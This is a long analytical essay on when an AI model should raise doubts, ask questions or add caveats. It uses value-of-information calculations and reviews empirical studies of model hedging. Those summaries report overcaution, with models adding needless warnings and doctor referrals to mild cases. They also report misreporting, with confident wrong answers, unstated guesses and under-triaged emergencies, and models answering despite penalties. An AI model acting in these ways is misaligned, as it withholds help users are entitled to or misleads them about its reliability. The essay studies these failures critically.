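When the sources give 5% and 10%, standard is the better choice whichever is right, so the owner gains nothing by finding out. When they give 5% and 25%, the owner should pay for express if there is no time to check. But half the time the rate is really 5%, and standard would have cost £12.50 less on average. Learning which source is right therefore saves an average of £6.25. If asking takes £1 worth of the owner's time, the net value is £5.25, so the assistant should ask.

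*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives a shortcut for choices between two options. News has value only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, and its value is then proportional to the distance from the threshold to the new estimate. In the parcel case, learning that the rate is 5% lowers the owner's estimate from 15% to 5%, which is 8.3 percentage points below the threshold. Multiplying that distance by the £150 loss gives the same £12.50.

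Settling a disagreement between sources on opposite sides of the threshold is therefore worth something, but not necessarily much. If the carrier reported 13% and the survey 14%, on either side of 13.3%, settling it would be worth only 25p, because neither choice could be far wrong. The credibility of the sources matters too. With rates of 5% and 25%, an owner who is 90% sure that the carrier's 5% is right should choose standard, and settling the disagreement is worth £1.75 instead of £6.25. An assistant that only counts how many sources disagree, or measures how far apart they are, would misjudge how much settling a disagreement is worth.

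The disagreement between 5% and 10% is worth raising when the loss is £300, but not always when the loss is larger. The value of settling it is zero for any loss up to £200, rises to a peak of about £3.33 at £267, and falls back to zero at £400. Above £400, express is the better choice on either figure, which is why the same sort of doubt was less worth mentioning for the wedding dress. The value tends to be highest when the person is close to indifferent between the options, because a little more evidence is then most likely to change the choice.

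### Perfect and partial information

Even an owner who knows the true rate doesn't know whether this particular parcel will be late. *Perfect information* would remove that doubt as well. With rates of 5% and 10% and a £150 loss, the owner would pay £30 for express in the 7.5% of cases where standard delivery would be late, and £10 for standard in the rest. The average cost would be £11.50, which is £9.75 less than the owner can manage now. Perfect information about this parcel is therefore worth £9.75, and none of that value comes from resolving the disagreement between the sources.

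The same £9.75 is the owner's expected *regret*. Regret is the loss from a choice compared with the best choice under the true facts. The owner chooses standard, but 7.5% of the time express would have saved £130.

*ECE 307*, an engineering course on decisions, points out that no partial answer can be worth more than perfect information. The value of perfect information is therefore a useful upper limit, even though such information is rarely available. If removing every doubt about a task would be worth 50p and any question costs the user £1 of time, the assistant can stop looking for questions to ask.

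Most real answers are partial and sometimes wrong, and even on a material question they can be too weak to change the choice. Suppose the sources give 5% and 25%, and a clerk at the carrier's office names the right figure 80% of the time. If the clerk says 5%, the owner's estimate drops to 9%, and standard costs £23.50 on average. If the clerk says 25%, the estimate rises to 21%, and the owner pays £30 for express. The average across the two answers is £26.75, so asking the clerk is worth £3.25, about half as much as learning the truth. Asking a clerk who is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the owner should choose express whatever the clerk says.

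All these figures treat a pound as equally valuable to the owner whatever happens. That is reasonable for postage but not for a decision that could bankrupt the shop. For people who dislike risk, the choice of measure matters. In an example from *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, two departments of one company could each learn the outcome of a gamble before choosing whether to take it. At some levels of risk aversion, the information that raises expected utility more does not have the higher buying price. The two measures are sure to agree across separate decisions only if utility rises in a straight line with money. An assistant that compares a doubt about postage with a doubt about a loan would do better to use buying prices, which users can also understand.

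### Reducing uncertainty is a different aim

An assistant that tries to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible may ask questions whose answers can't change its choice. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly over more possibilities. A question's *information gain* is how much its answer is expected to reduce entropy. If the parcel is equally likely to be in any of eight weight bands, learning the band reduces entropy by three bits (equivalent to three fair coin flips). Learning which of two equally credible sources is right reduces it by one bit. An assistant that ranked questions by information gain would therefore ask about the weight first, though the answer wouldn't affect the choice. It would also rate the disagreement between 5% and 10% as highly as the one between 5% and 25%.

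Frankel and Kamenica give an example in which the best action changes when someone's estimate crosses 50%. News that moves the estimate from 49% to 90% is therefore valuable, while news that moves it from 51% to 90% is worth nothing to the decision, although the change is almost as large. They also prove that there is no decision problem in which the value of information matches the straight-line distance between old and new beliefs.

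Entropy does match a decision problem, but an unusual one. It measures the expected penalty from uncertainty for someone who must state a probability for every possibility, and whose penalty grows without limit as the probability they gave to the truth approaches zero. Forecasters are sometimes scored (and language models trained) in roughly this way, but people choosing between two kinds of postage are not.

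Entropy is easier to defend when an assistant has no idea what the user will do with an answer. Frankel and Kamenica show that, for a question with two possible answers, entropy is equivalent to facing a collection of two-option decisions that includes every possible threshold and gives the most weight to the extreme ones. A threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This would be a sensible default for an encyclopedia, whose readers might want the facts for anything, but an assistant usually knows more about what its user is deciding. If the user has mentioned a parcel and two prices, the assistant should use them.

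### From questions to caveats

The formula so far is for questions, which the assistant asks to get information from the user. A caveat gives the user information the assistant already has, and the user decides what to do about it. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe work from the 1990s on a very similar problem. Flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens of readings. If something went wrong during a burn, they had to decide quickly whether to stop the burn. Continuing could destroy the engines or the Shuttle, and stopping too soon could leave the Shuttle short of the speed it needed. Horvitz and Barry wanted the software to show the readings that would improve the decision and hide those that would only slow it down.

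They first assumed that the engineer was an expert. The software works out which action the expert would choose after seeing only some of the readings, and scores that action using everything it knows. It then does the same with an extra reading on the screen. The difference between the scores is the *expected value of revealed information*, and it is zero if the expert's action stays the same. For less experienced users, Horvitz and Barry replaced the expert's choice with a prediction of what the person would actually do. In simplified form, the value of a caveat is then

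Σ P(a | caveat) EU(a) − Σ P(a | no caveat) EU(a) − cost of reading

where P is the probability that the user takes action a, and EU(a) is its expected utility given everything the assistant knows.

Suppose the sources give 5% and 25%, and the owner, who has seen only the carrier's 5%, is about to choose standard. The assistant's estimate is 15%, at which express costs £2.50 less than standard on average. If the owner switches because of a caveat about the survey, the caveat is worth £2.50, minus a little for the time spent reading it. This is less than £6.25 because the caveat reveals the disagreement without settling it. If the owner can then settle it with a phone call that takes £1 of time, the expected cost, including the call, falls to £24.75 and the caveat is worth £7.75. So a caveat is often most useful when it includes a way to find out more.

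A caveat can also do harm. With rates of 5% and 10%, the owner should choose standard. If a warning that the sources disagree frightens one owner in five into paying for express, it costs an average of £1.75 per owner, not counting reading time. Asking a question can't cause this kind of loss if the person who gets the answer uses it sensibly.

The possibility of harm seems to justify hiding facts from users who might overreact, which is what the U.S. Supreme Court objected to in *Basic*. An assistant could avoid this by using both of Horvitz and Barry's measures. It would decide whether to raise a doubt by asking if the doubt could change a sensible user's choice, and use its predictions about the actual user only to decide on the wording. It would still leave out the harmful warning above, because standard is the right choice on either figure.

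Predicting what users will do is difficult. Horvitz and Barry had expert trainers build models of what a trainee believes, often by removing the subtleties from the expert's model. They thought the extra effort was worthwhile for training but used the simpler expert version for live monitoring. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) instead use data to learn how showing information affects people's judgments. At least two people judge each case, one with the extra information and one without it, and the value of showing it is the expected reduction in error. If the system may show the information in only 10% of cases, the best policy is to show it in the 10% with the highest values, leaving out any with a negative value. A policy based on poor estimates can do worse than never showing the information, and the possible damage grows with the size of the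 estimation errors and the share of cases in which it is shown.

Giacchetta and colleagues found in user studies that having the learned policy choose when to show the information sometimes worked better than letting people request it, but the advantage varied between tasks. They suspect that people are less likely to follow advice they haven't asked for. If so, even a correct estimate of a fact's value to a user who believes it will overstate how much an unrequested caveat helps.

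A caveat can also affect what the user checks next. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives advice and decides how much more information to gather at their own expense. Advice can make the final decision worse on average when there are three or more possible states of the world, but not when there are only two. In one example, a patient might have a mild condition that treatment helps slightly, a severe one that it helps a lot, or a third in which treatment does harm. A doctor without advice would run tests, but advice can leave the doctor confident enough to skip them, even though they would have led to a better decision. In a variant with four states, advice draws attention away from the distinctions with the highest stakes. These results are theoretical and assume that people weigh every expense correctly, so the problem doesn't depend on anyone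 being lazy or gullible.

### When the assistant does not know what the user cares about

One objection is that an assistant rarely knows the user's utilities. The owner in the example put the loss from a late parcel at £150, but real users seldom give such figures, and many losses have no price.

The usual reply is to treat the user's priorities as one more uncertain fact, as Dong and colleagues do by including them in the unknown state s. Suppose both sources agree on a late rate of 10%. The assistant thinks there is a 95% chance that a late parcel would cost £150 and a 5% chance that it would cost £1,000 because of some occasion the owner hasn't mentioned. If it acts now, it should choose standard, at an expected cost of £29.25. If it first asks whether the parcel has to arrive by a particular date, it can choose standard for ordinary parcels and express for urgent ones, which lowers the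 expected cost to £25.25 and makes the question worth £4.

The assistant often doesn't need to ask. At a 10% late rate, express is worth paying for only if a late parcel would cost more than £200. The assistant can tell the owner, "Standard is cheaper unless a late delivery would cost you more than about £200," which provides the same £4 of value without a round of questions. This works whenever the user knows something the assistant doesn't and can easily compare it with a threshold. It works less well if users don't know their own priorities, or if the advice would need five such conditions.

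Uncertainty about the stakes also brings the calculation closer to the Supreme Court's test in *TSC*. That test counts doubts that a reasonable person would weigh, even if they don't change the outcome. In the calculation, by contrast, settling a disagreement between 5% and 10% is worth nothing when the loss is £150. But suppose the assistant thinks losses of £150 and £300 are equally likely, and the owner knows which it is. Settling the disagreement is now worth the average of £0 and £2.50, or £1.25. The more uncertain the assistant is about the threshold, the wider the range of disagreements it should mention. So the looser legal test may simply be the result of applying the stricter one when the writer doesn't know the reader well.

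The assistant still has to estimate the 95% and 5%, and if it guesses badly about the user, it will misjudge what to ask. The guess often doesn't need to be precise, because many doubts stay on the same side of the threshold for any plausible loss. If the assistant has no basis for a guess, it can use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

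### Missing options

The formula takes the maximum over a list of actions, so it undervalues any fact that matters only to an action not on the list. The parcel's weight has been immaterial so far because the owner had only two options. Suppose a local courier would deliver on time for £18 but refuses anything over two kilograms, and a refused parcel would arrive late. The sources give 5% and 25%, so without the courier the best choice is express at £30. If the parcel is equally likely to be over or under the limit, learning its weight saves £12 half the time and is worth £6. An assistant that hadn't thought of the courier would put the value at zero and have no sign of the error.

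A graduate student in operations research writes in *Value of Information: Four Examples*, on LessWrong, that decision analysts usually assume a "small world", in which their model is complete and unbiased. But in a decision such as choosing a career, finding the options is probably harder than picking between them, and someone who hasn't done any research can't predict very well what it will turn up.

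This seems the most serious objection to the formula, because more careful estimates can't fix it. An assistant can spend some effort looking for options before it values any doubts, and tell the user which ones it compared. "I compared standard and express" is only five words, and a user who knows about the courier can then mention it. On familiar tasks, the important options are mostly well known, so the list is unlikely to be far off. On unfamiliar tasks, an assistant should trust its judgment of what is immaterial much less.

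Options also disappear as work goes on. Once the owner has handed over the parcel, knowing the true late rate is worth nothing for this delivery. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose an upper limit on the value of a late answer. If a share C of the steps taken so far depended on the missing information, the answer can be worth at most 1 − C times its value at the start. To measure the effect, they removed a detail from a task's instructions and gave it to the AI agent after a set fraction of the work was done.

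On one set of tasks where the instructions left out the goal, agents that never learned it succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time, compared with 80% for agents with full instructions. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised success to 78%, but supplying it at the 30% mark raised it only to 50%, and by 70% it made no difference. When the missing detail was an input, such as which data source to use, the gain started smaller but faded more gradually. Agents that received the input 90% of the way through did worse than agents that never received it. Some of these groups were small, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. An agent that is unsure of the goal should ask before it starts, but it can often look around for itself before asking about a data source.

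### Doubts that matter only together

An assistant that values its doubts one at a time can miss doubts that matter only in combination. Suppose the owner's best option currently costs £25 on average. A parcel locker would cost £5, but only if the parcel fits and the customer has an account. If either condition fails, the parcel comes back and the owner loses another £60. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding.

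If the assistant learns only that the parcel fits, the locker still isn't worthwhile, because there is a 50% chance of losing £60. The same is true if it learns only that the customer has an account. Each question is therefore worth nothing on its own, and an assistant that considers one question at a time asks neither. Together, the questions are worth £5, because there is a 25% chance that both answers are yes, which would save the owner £20. If each question costs £1 and the assistant asks the second only after a yes to the first, the expected cost is £1.50 and the net value is £3.50.

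Pieces of information can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. If either of two phone calls would settle the disagreement between 5% and 25%, each is worth £6.25 alone, but making both is still worth £6.25. *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989) explains that the value of combined information doesn't generally equal the sum of the separate values, because the best action changes in jumps.

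An assistant could in principle calculate the value of every combination of doubts, but ten doubts have 1,023 combinations and twenty have over a million. Horvitz and Barry faced the same problem with engine readings. They suggested valuing readings one at a time, looking only a few steps ahead, or grouping related readings and valuing each group as a unit. Grouping looks the most promising for an assistant if it groups doubts by the option they affect. For each option it has rejected, the assistant can ask what would have to be true for that option to be the best, and then value those conditions together. In the locker example, this identifies the two questions about size and the account. Grouping will still miss some combinations, such as those with doubts that affect several options, but it takes far less work than valuing every combination.

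### Facts that change no choice

People often want to know facts that the formula values at zero because they make no difference to what people do. A patient with only one possible treatment may still want to hear how likely it is to work, and a shop owner may want to know about a mistake the assistant made even if it has already corrected it.

Sometimes this is because the analyst has defined the decision too narrowly. The patient may also have to decide whether to take time off work or write a will, and the owner has to decide how closely to check the assistant next time. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that every possible source of information is more valuable in one decision problem than in another exactly when the first problem consists of the second plus a separate decision made alongside it. Adding a decision can therefore give value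 to a fact that had none for the original choice, and it never reduces a fact's value. Most arguments from trust and accountability seem to depend on a further decision of this kind. Users need to know about an assistant's errors because they will have to decide how far to rely on it. An owner who signs a customs form may later have to answer for the weight on it, and might weigh the parcel first if they know the figure is a guess.

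Almost any fact could matter to some later decision, so an assistant that counted every such decision would end up mentioning everything. It can reasonably give most weight to decisions that the user is likely to face soon and would not otherwise be well prepared for. To cover what was left out, Horvitz and Barry let engineers call up any reading that the software had not displayed, though this helps only people who know to ask.

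Consent is harder to fit into the formula. Suppose the courier will book a delivery only if the owner lets it pass the customer's phone number to advertisers. An assistant that is 99% sure the owner would agree will calculate that asking has almost no value. But a prediction that the owner would agree doesn't give the assistant the owner's consent, and the customer may have a say too. Adding a large bonus to the utility of every outcome in which the assistant asked first would make the formula give the right answer, but only because someone had already decided that the assistant should ask.

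It seems more honest to treat consent as a separate duty. The assistant would ask whenever someone has a right to refuse, and use the value of information to decide which other doubts to raise. Dong and colleagues make a similar exception in the opposite direction, saying that users should be free to decline a question or go ahead without clarification, even if the formula favours asking.

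## How models hedge in ordinary answers

An assistant that followed the formula would mention only the few doubts that could change a decision, and it would be specific about them. Researchers have studied what models do by giving them ordinary questions, without asking how confident they are, and examining the hedges, warnings and questions in the replies. Models often give wrong answers with no sign of doubt, yet they also add many warnings that few users need.

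### Wrong answers that sound sure

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters divided the replies between them and coded the wording of each as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between. Plain statements went into the middle group. The percentages they report correspond to these counts, which cover both versions of the questions and leave out replies that gave no answer:

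| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers | 128 | 390 | 518 |
| Right answers | 72 | 579 | 651 |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the others, so a hedge is some evidence of an error. Whether that evidence helps depends on how likely an error must be before the reader should check. A reader who should check any answer with more than a 50% chance of being wrong can check the hedged answers and accept the rest. If checking is so easy that the threshold is 30%, the reader should check every answer, hedged or not.

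When a detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the user meant, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. The wording of the answers gave little sign of this higher error rate. Wrong answers included a hedge 27.3% of the time when a detail was missing and 22.3% when the question was complete, a difference that could easily be chance. A few words such as "Assuming you mean Geronimo" would have been enough to state an assumption, but only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated one or mentioned the gap. Sadi and colleagues found these by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some.

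The 75.3% figure probably overstates how often the models gave no sign of doubt, because the middle group included weak qualifiers such as "likely". The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging. The raters agreed only moderately about wording until they reread the definitions and scored it again. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

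The same models readily warned about real-world dangers. Sadi and colleagues also asked them 50 harmless safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and 91% of the replies included a safety caveat. The share rose to 99% when the user began with "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even though some of the questions were about ladders or grease fires. Many of these caveats were no doubt sensible, but a topic that sounds dangerous seems to prompt a warning much more consistently than an unreliable answer does.

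### Medical advice

Medicine is a good place to study warnings because doctors can judge how urgent a case is. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin collected 227 real queries that patients had posted on medical websites. All the patients had undiagnosed symptoms, and none mentioned seeing a doctor in person. A doctor and a psychologist rated 40 queries as high urgency, 110 as intermediate and 77 as low, which meant that online advice would be enough at first.

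In July 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 each answered every query, which gave 908 responses. GPT-4o then rated the strongest advice in each response on a five-point scale:

1. No disclaimer or referral.
2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor".
3. Advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse.
4. Advice to see a doctor.
5. Advice to see a doctor urgently.

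About 97% of responses advised seeing a professional in some form. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases, and only 4 of the 160 responses to high-urgency queries scored below 4. But the published counts imply that even for low-urgency queries, at least 57% of responses told the patient outright to see a doctor.

Some of that advice may still have been reasonable, since a model can't examine anyone. But "see a doctor if the rash spreads or hasn't cleared up in a week" would usually be more useful than "see a doctor". Models may give such conditional advice more often than the figures suggest. Human raters used the third category more than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o probably counted some conditional advice as unconditional.

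In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model isn't a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and deliberately left out advice to consult one. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for those of 2025. Grok 3 included none, which is consistent with the Charité study, where 89% of its responses told the patient to see a doctor, because such advice didn't count as a disclaimer.

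Sharma and colleagues regard the decline as a danger to patients and want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The adapted part would be valuable. But "I am an AI" is boilerplate, so its disappearance may be little loss. (The trend is also rough, because the sample included different models each year and only one from 2022.)

The placement of the disclaimers is more worrying. Over the whole period, models attached them to 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions. Models that interpreted medical images did better, adding disclaimers more often to high-risk images than to low-risk ones.

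*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice itself. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways to get 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. It recommended less urgent care than necessary in 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. DHInsights (2026) reports that it also sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor. In one case, its explanation described signs of early respiratory failure, but it then advised the patient to wait.

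The Charité scale is too coarse to detect some of these failures. Advice to book an appointment would score a respectable 4 but could be fatal for someone with ketoacidosis. The ChatGPT Health cases were a stress test, so the failure rate in everyday use may be lower.

### Extra length and the wording of the request

Simple questions leave little to be uncertain about, so anything a model adds to the answer is easy to spot. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) presents YapBench, a test made of 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. The prompts are 126 simple factual questions, 118 requests for one line of code, and 60 empty or vague messages such as "it doesn't work", to which the best reply is a short question or acknowledgment. The score is the number of characters beyond a minimal answer.

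Of 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) did best, with about 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 averaged 87, mostly because of the vague messages. Its median excess was 190 characters on those, 50 on factual questions and 21 on code. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21, across 57 models).

YapBench measures excess length without separating caveats from other padding, so it is only indirect evidence of over-hedging. When Borisov and colleagues asked models for the largest planet in the solar system, the longer replies mostly added facts about Jupiter's size.

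*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), by a high-school student, finds that how much models hedge depends heavily on how the user phrases the request. The experiment used 50 factual questions and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each question had three versions: one that invited caveats and nuances, one with nothing added, and one that demanded a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered each version once, giving 900 responses. GPT-4o-mini scored them from 0 for no hedging to 4 for avoiding any commitment.

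| Average hedging score | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Matters of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

A human rater gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini in only 67 of 100 cases, but the differences between conditions are too large for this disagreement to explain. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a demanding tone from that of an explicit instruction, since one version of the request asks for caveats and another forbids them. Still, the questions were the same throughout and only the request changed, so the amount of hedging in an answer is a poor guide to how uncertain the subject is.

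When invited to add caveats, one model answered that water boils at 100°C at sea level but that this varies with atmospheric pressure. The caveat was practically useless because the question had already specified sea level. Given the same invitation, all three models hedged heavily about how many continents there are, which is reasonable because the number depends on the convention. When told to give a straight answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that eating meat is unethical, then told the user that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading. This was the only response that included such self-criticism.

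### When agents stop to ask

Agents that carry out tasks can raise a doubt by stopping to ask about it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. According to Cosmic JS, a software company, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

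Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 21% it needed test results or other diagnostic information, and in 13% the request was vague or incomplete. In another 12% it lacked passwords or access, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action.

Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The pattern is weak evidence of good judgment, because complex tasks contain more doubts of every kind, so an agent that picked doubts to ask about at random would also ask more often on them. A better test would measure how often the user's reply changed what the agent did next, which Anthropic doesn't report.

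When users interrupted the agent, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases the agent probably should have asked a question first, but in others users may have been correcting mistakes that no question would have prevented.

### Too many hedges, or hedges in the wrong places?

These findings seem less contradictory if the main problem is where models hedge rather than how much. In Sadi and colleagues' study, models left most errors unhedged while hedging some correct answers, and ChatGPT Health played down emergencies while telling users with mild cases to see a doctor. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work with a similar pattern, in which models explained probabilities less often when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

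If models put hedges in the wrong places, changing the number of hedges won't fix the problem. Suppose a developer doubled the number in Sadi and colleagues' sample without improving where they went. The models would then hedge 144 right answers, twice as many as before, and 256 wrong ones, which would still leave half the errors without a hedge. Halving the number would put hedges on fewer right answers but leave more errors without one.

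Models don't place hedges at random, though. The models in the Charité study responded clearly to urgency, and those in Sadi and colleagues' study were about twice as likely to hedge a wrong answer as a right one. In some areas, models also hedge too often. When 97% of medical responses recommend a professional, the recommendation alone barely distinguishes one patient from another, so only its strength and conditions can be informative. "Badly placed" therefore seems the best short description of hedging in factual answers and triage, but medical referrals are also too frequent in mild cases. YapBench and the Claude Code data can't show whether the problem is placement or frequency, because they measure how much a model adds or asks, not which additions a user needed.

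None of these studies tests materiality directly. They use correctness, urgency or complexity as a substitute, and each can mislead. A wrong answer about Geronimo may not affect anything the user does. A hedge on a correct answer isn't necessarily a false flag either, because a model that is only 60% sure should often say so, even though it will be right most of the time.

### What a count of hedge words leaves out

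Counts depend heavily on the definition used. The two medical studies tested overlapping groups of models, yet their totals were about 1% and 97%. Even a count based on a perfect definition would miss much of what matters.

Hedge words have uses besides expressing doubt. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many concepts have vague edges and that hedges make them fuzzier or sharper. In "a tomato is technically a fruit", "technically" is a hedge in this sense but expresses no doubt. In "this drug may cause drowsiness", "may" describes a known risk rather than the model's uncertainty. The paper also cites findings that models' expressions of uncertainty don't reliably track their internal certainty, so even a hedge that sounds like doubt may not reflect any.

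Counting hedge words also misses flags that contain none. "Standard is cheaper unless a late delivery would cost you more than £200" would probably be counted as a plain statement, while "It might possibly be late", which is nearly useless, would count as two hedges.

Counting hedges also doesn't show what the model left out. An answer with no caveats may be complete, or it may omit a conflict between two sources. To tell which, a researcher has to know what information the model had and what the user was deciding. Even then, the same wording affects readers differently.

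### Why models hedge as they do

Researchers often attribute hedging to training on human preferences, in which raters compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Demands Are All You Need* suggests that raters reward cautious, many-sided answers to contested questions. Evidence from factual questions suggests the opposite. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined several public sets of rated answers and found expressions of uncertainty in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. That gap is small, and raters may have rejected some of the uncertain answers because they were worse answers.

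Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested a *reward model*, a program that learns from such ratings and scores answers during training. They gave it openings such as "I think it's" without an answer, so that only the wording could affect the score. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average and uncertain ones −1.86. In the GPT-3 family, the versions without this kind of training expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the version with it expressed certainty more often. For models of that period, human ratings seem more likely to have caused too few hedges than too many.

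AI judges, which now do much of the rating, may have the opposite bias. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 answers about images without changing the claims. They changed "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three AI judges, whose average scores for the original answers were between 2.1 and 2.4, scored the reworded answers about 0.2 points higher. In a training set labelled by AI judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on it, a small model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

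This is the best evidence for any proposed cause of over-hedging, because it compares the same model before and after training. But the rewording combined hedges with stock phrases, so either could account for the judges' preference, and the experiment trained only one small model. Liang and colleagues show that AI judges can cause over-hedging, but how much they contribute to it in commercial assistants is still unknown.

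Length bias is better established, though its link to hedging is less direct. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that training on human feedback worked to a surprising extent by making answers longer, and *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between length and a reward model's preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to change one feature at a time. Preference models chose the longer version about 60% of the time. When the rewritten answer was vaguer, reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human raters in more than half of cases, usually because the models rated the vague version too highly. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague claims less because they are harder to prove wrong. These biases would reward a model for padding an answer with general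 caveats, but they would equally reward padding it with irrelevant facts.

Fear of liability is a popular explanation for medical warnings. Reis and colleagues think the frequency of disclaimers suggests that developers are aware of the legal risk, but they offer no direct evidence that this risk is the cause. Sharma and colleagues' results fit the explanation poorly, because the disclaimer a cautious lawyer would presumably want most, "I am not a doctor", had almost vanished by 2025.

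Commercial pressure can also lead to fewer warnings. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), users complained that the previous model was too cautious, so the company cut unnecessary refusals, caveats and defensive preambles. In its example, a user wants help with the path of an arrow over a very long distance. The old model begins with a long explanation of what it can't help with. The new one starts on the problem and calculates a maximum range of 845 metres without air resistance. It also includes a clearly material caveat, that real arrows typically reach only 200 to 350 metres. OpenAI doesn't report whether useful caveats generally survived the change.

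Training against overconfidence could plausibly also cause over-hedging, if a model learns that cautious wording is safe whether or not it knows the answer, but none of these studies isolates the effect. There is a clearer argument for why models guess without saying so. Sadi and colleagues cite Kalai and others, who point out that guessing is the best strategy on a test that counts only correct answers, because abstaining gets no credit. The models in Sadi and colleagues' study guessed about two-thirds of the time when a detail was missing, as this argument predicts, though the study wasn't designed to show why.

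## Tests that put a price on being wrong

Whether a doubt is material depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, so an assistant with good judgment should behave differently when the stakes change. Researchers can test this by asking a model a set of questions, telling it how many points it will lose for each wrong answer, and then varying the penalty. A model that takes the stakes into account will decline more questions as the penalty rises.

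### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −λ (the Greek letter lambda, standing for the penalty) and abstaining scores 0. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c)λ = c(1 + λ) − λ

This is at least zero when c ≥ λ/(1 + λ), so the model should answer above that level of confidence and abstain below it.

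| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score from an answer with 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | +0.90 |
| 10 | 90.9% | +0.45 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −4.05 |

The same answer, held with the same confidence, is worth giving at the first two penalties and not at the third.

A user who gets no answer may be worse off, so abstaining can also deserve a penalty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives a more general threshold for answering: the score for abstaining minus the score for a wrong answer, divided by the difference between the scores for right and wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10, deducting 5 points for abstaining lowers the threshold from 90.9% to 5/11, or about 45%.

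### RiskEval

Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, RiskEval, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026). They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). They told the models the scoring rule, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence, but didn't mention the threshold.

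The models kept answering almost every question, however large the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Their mistake was to answer even when their confidence was too low to risk the penalty. Wang and colleagues then told the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer and to abstain in those cases, but this made almost no difference.

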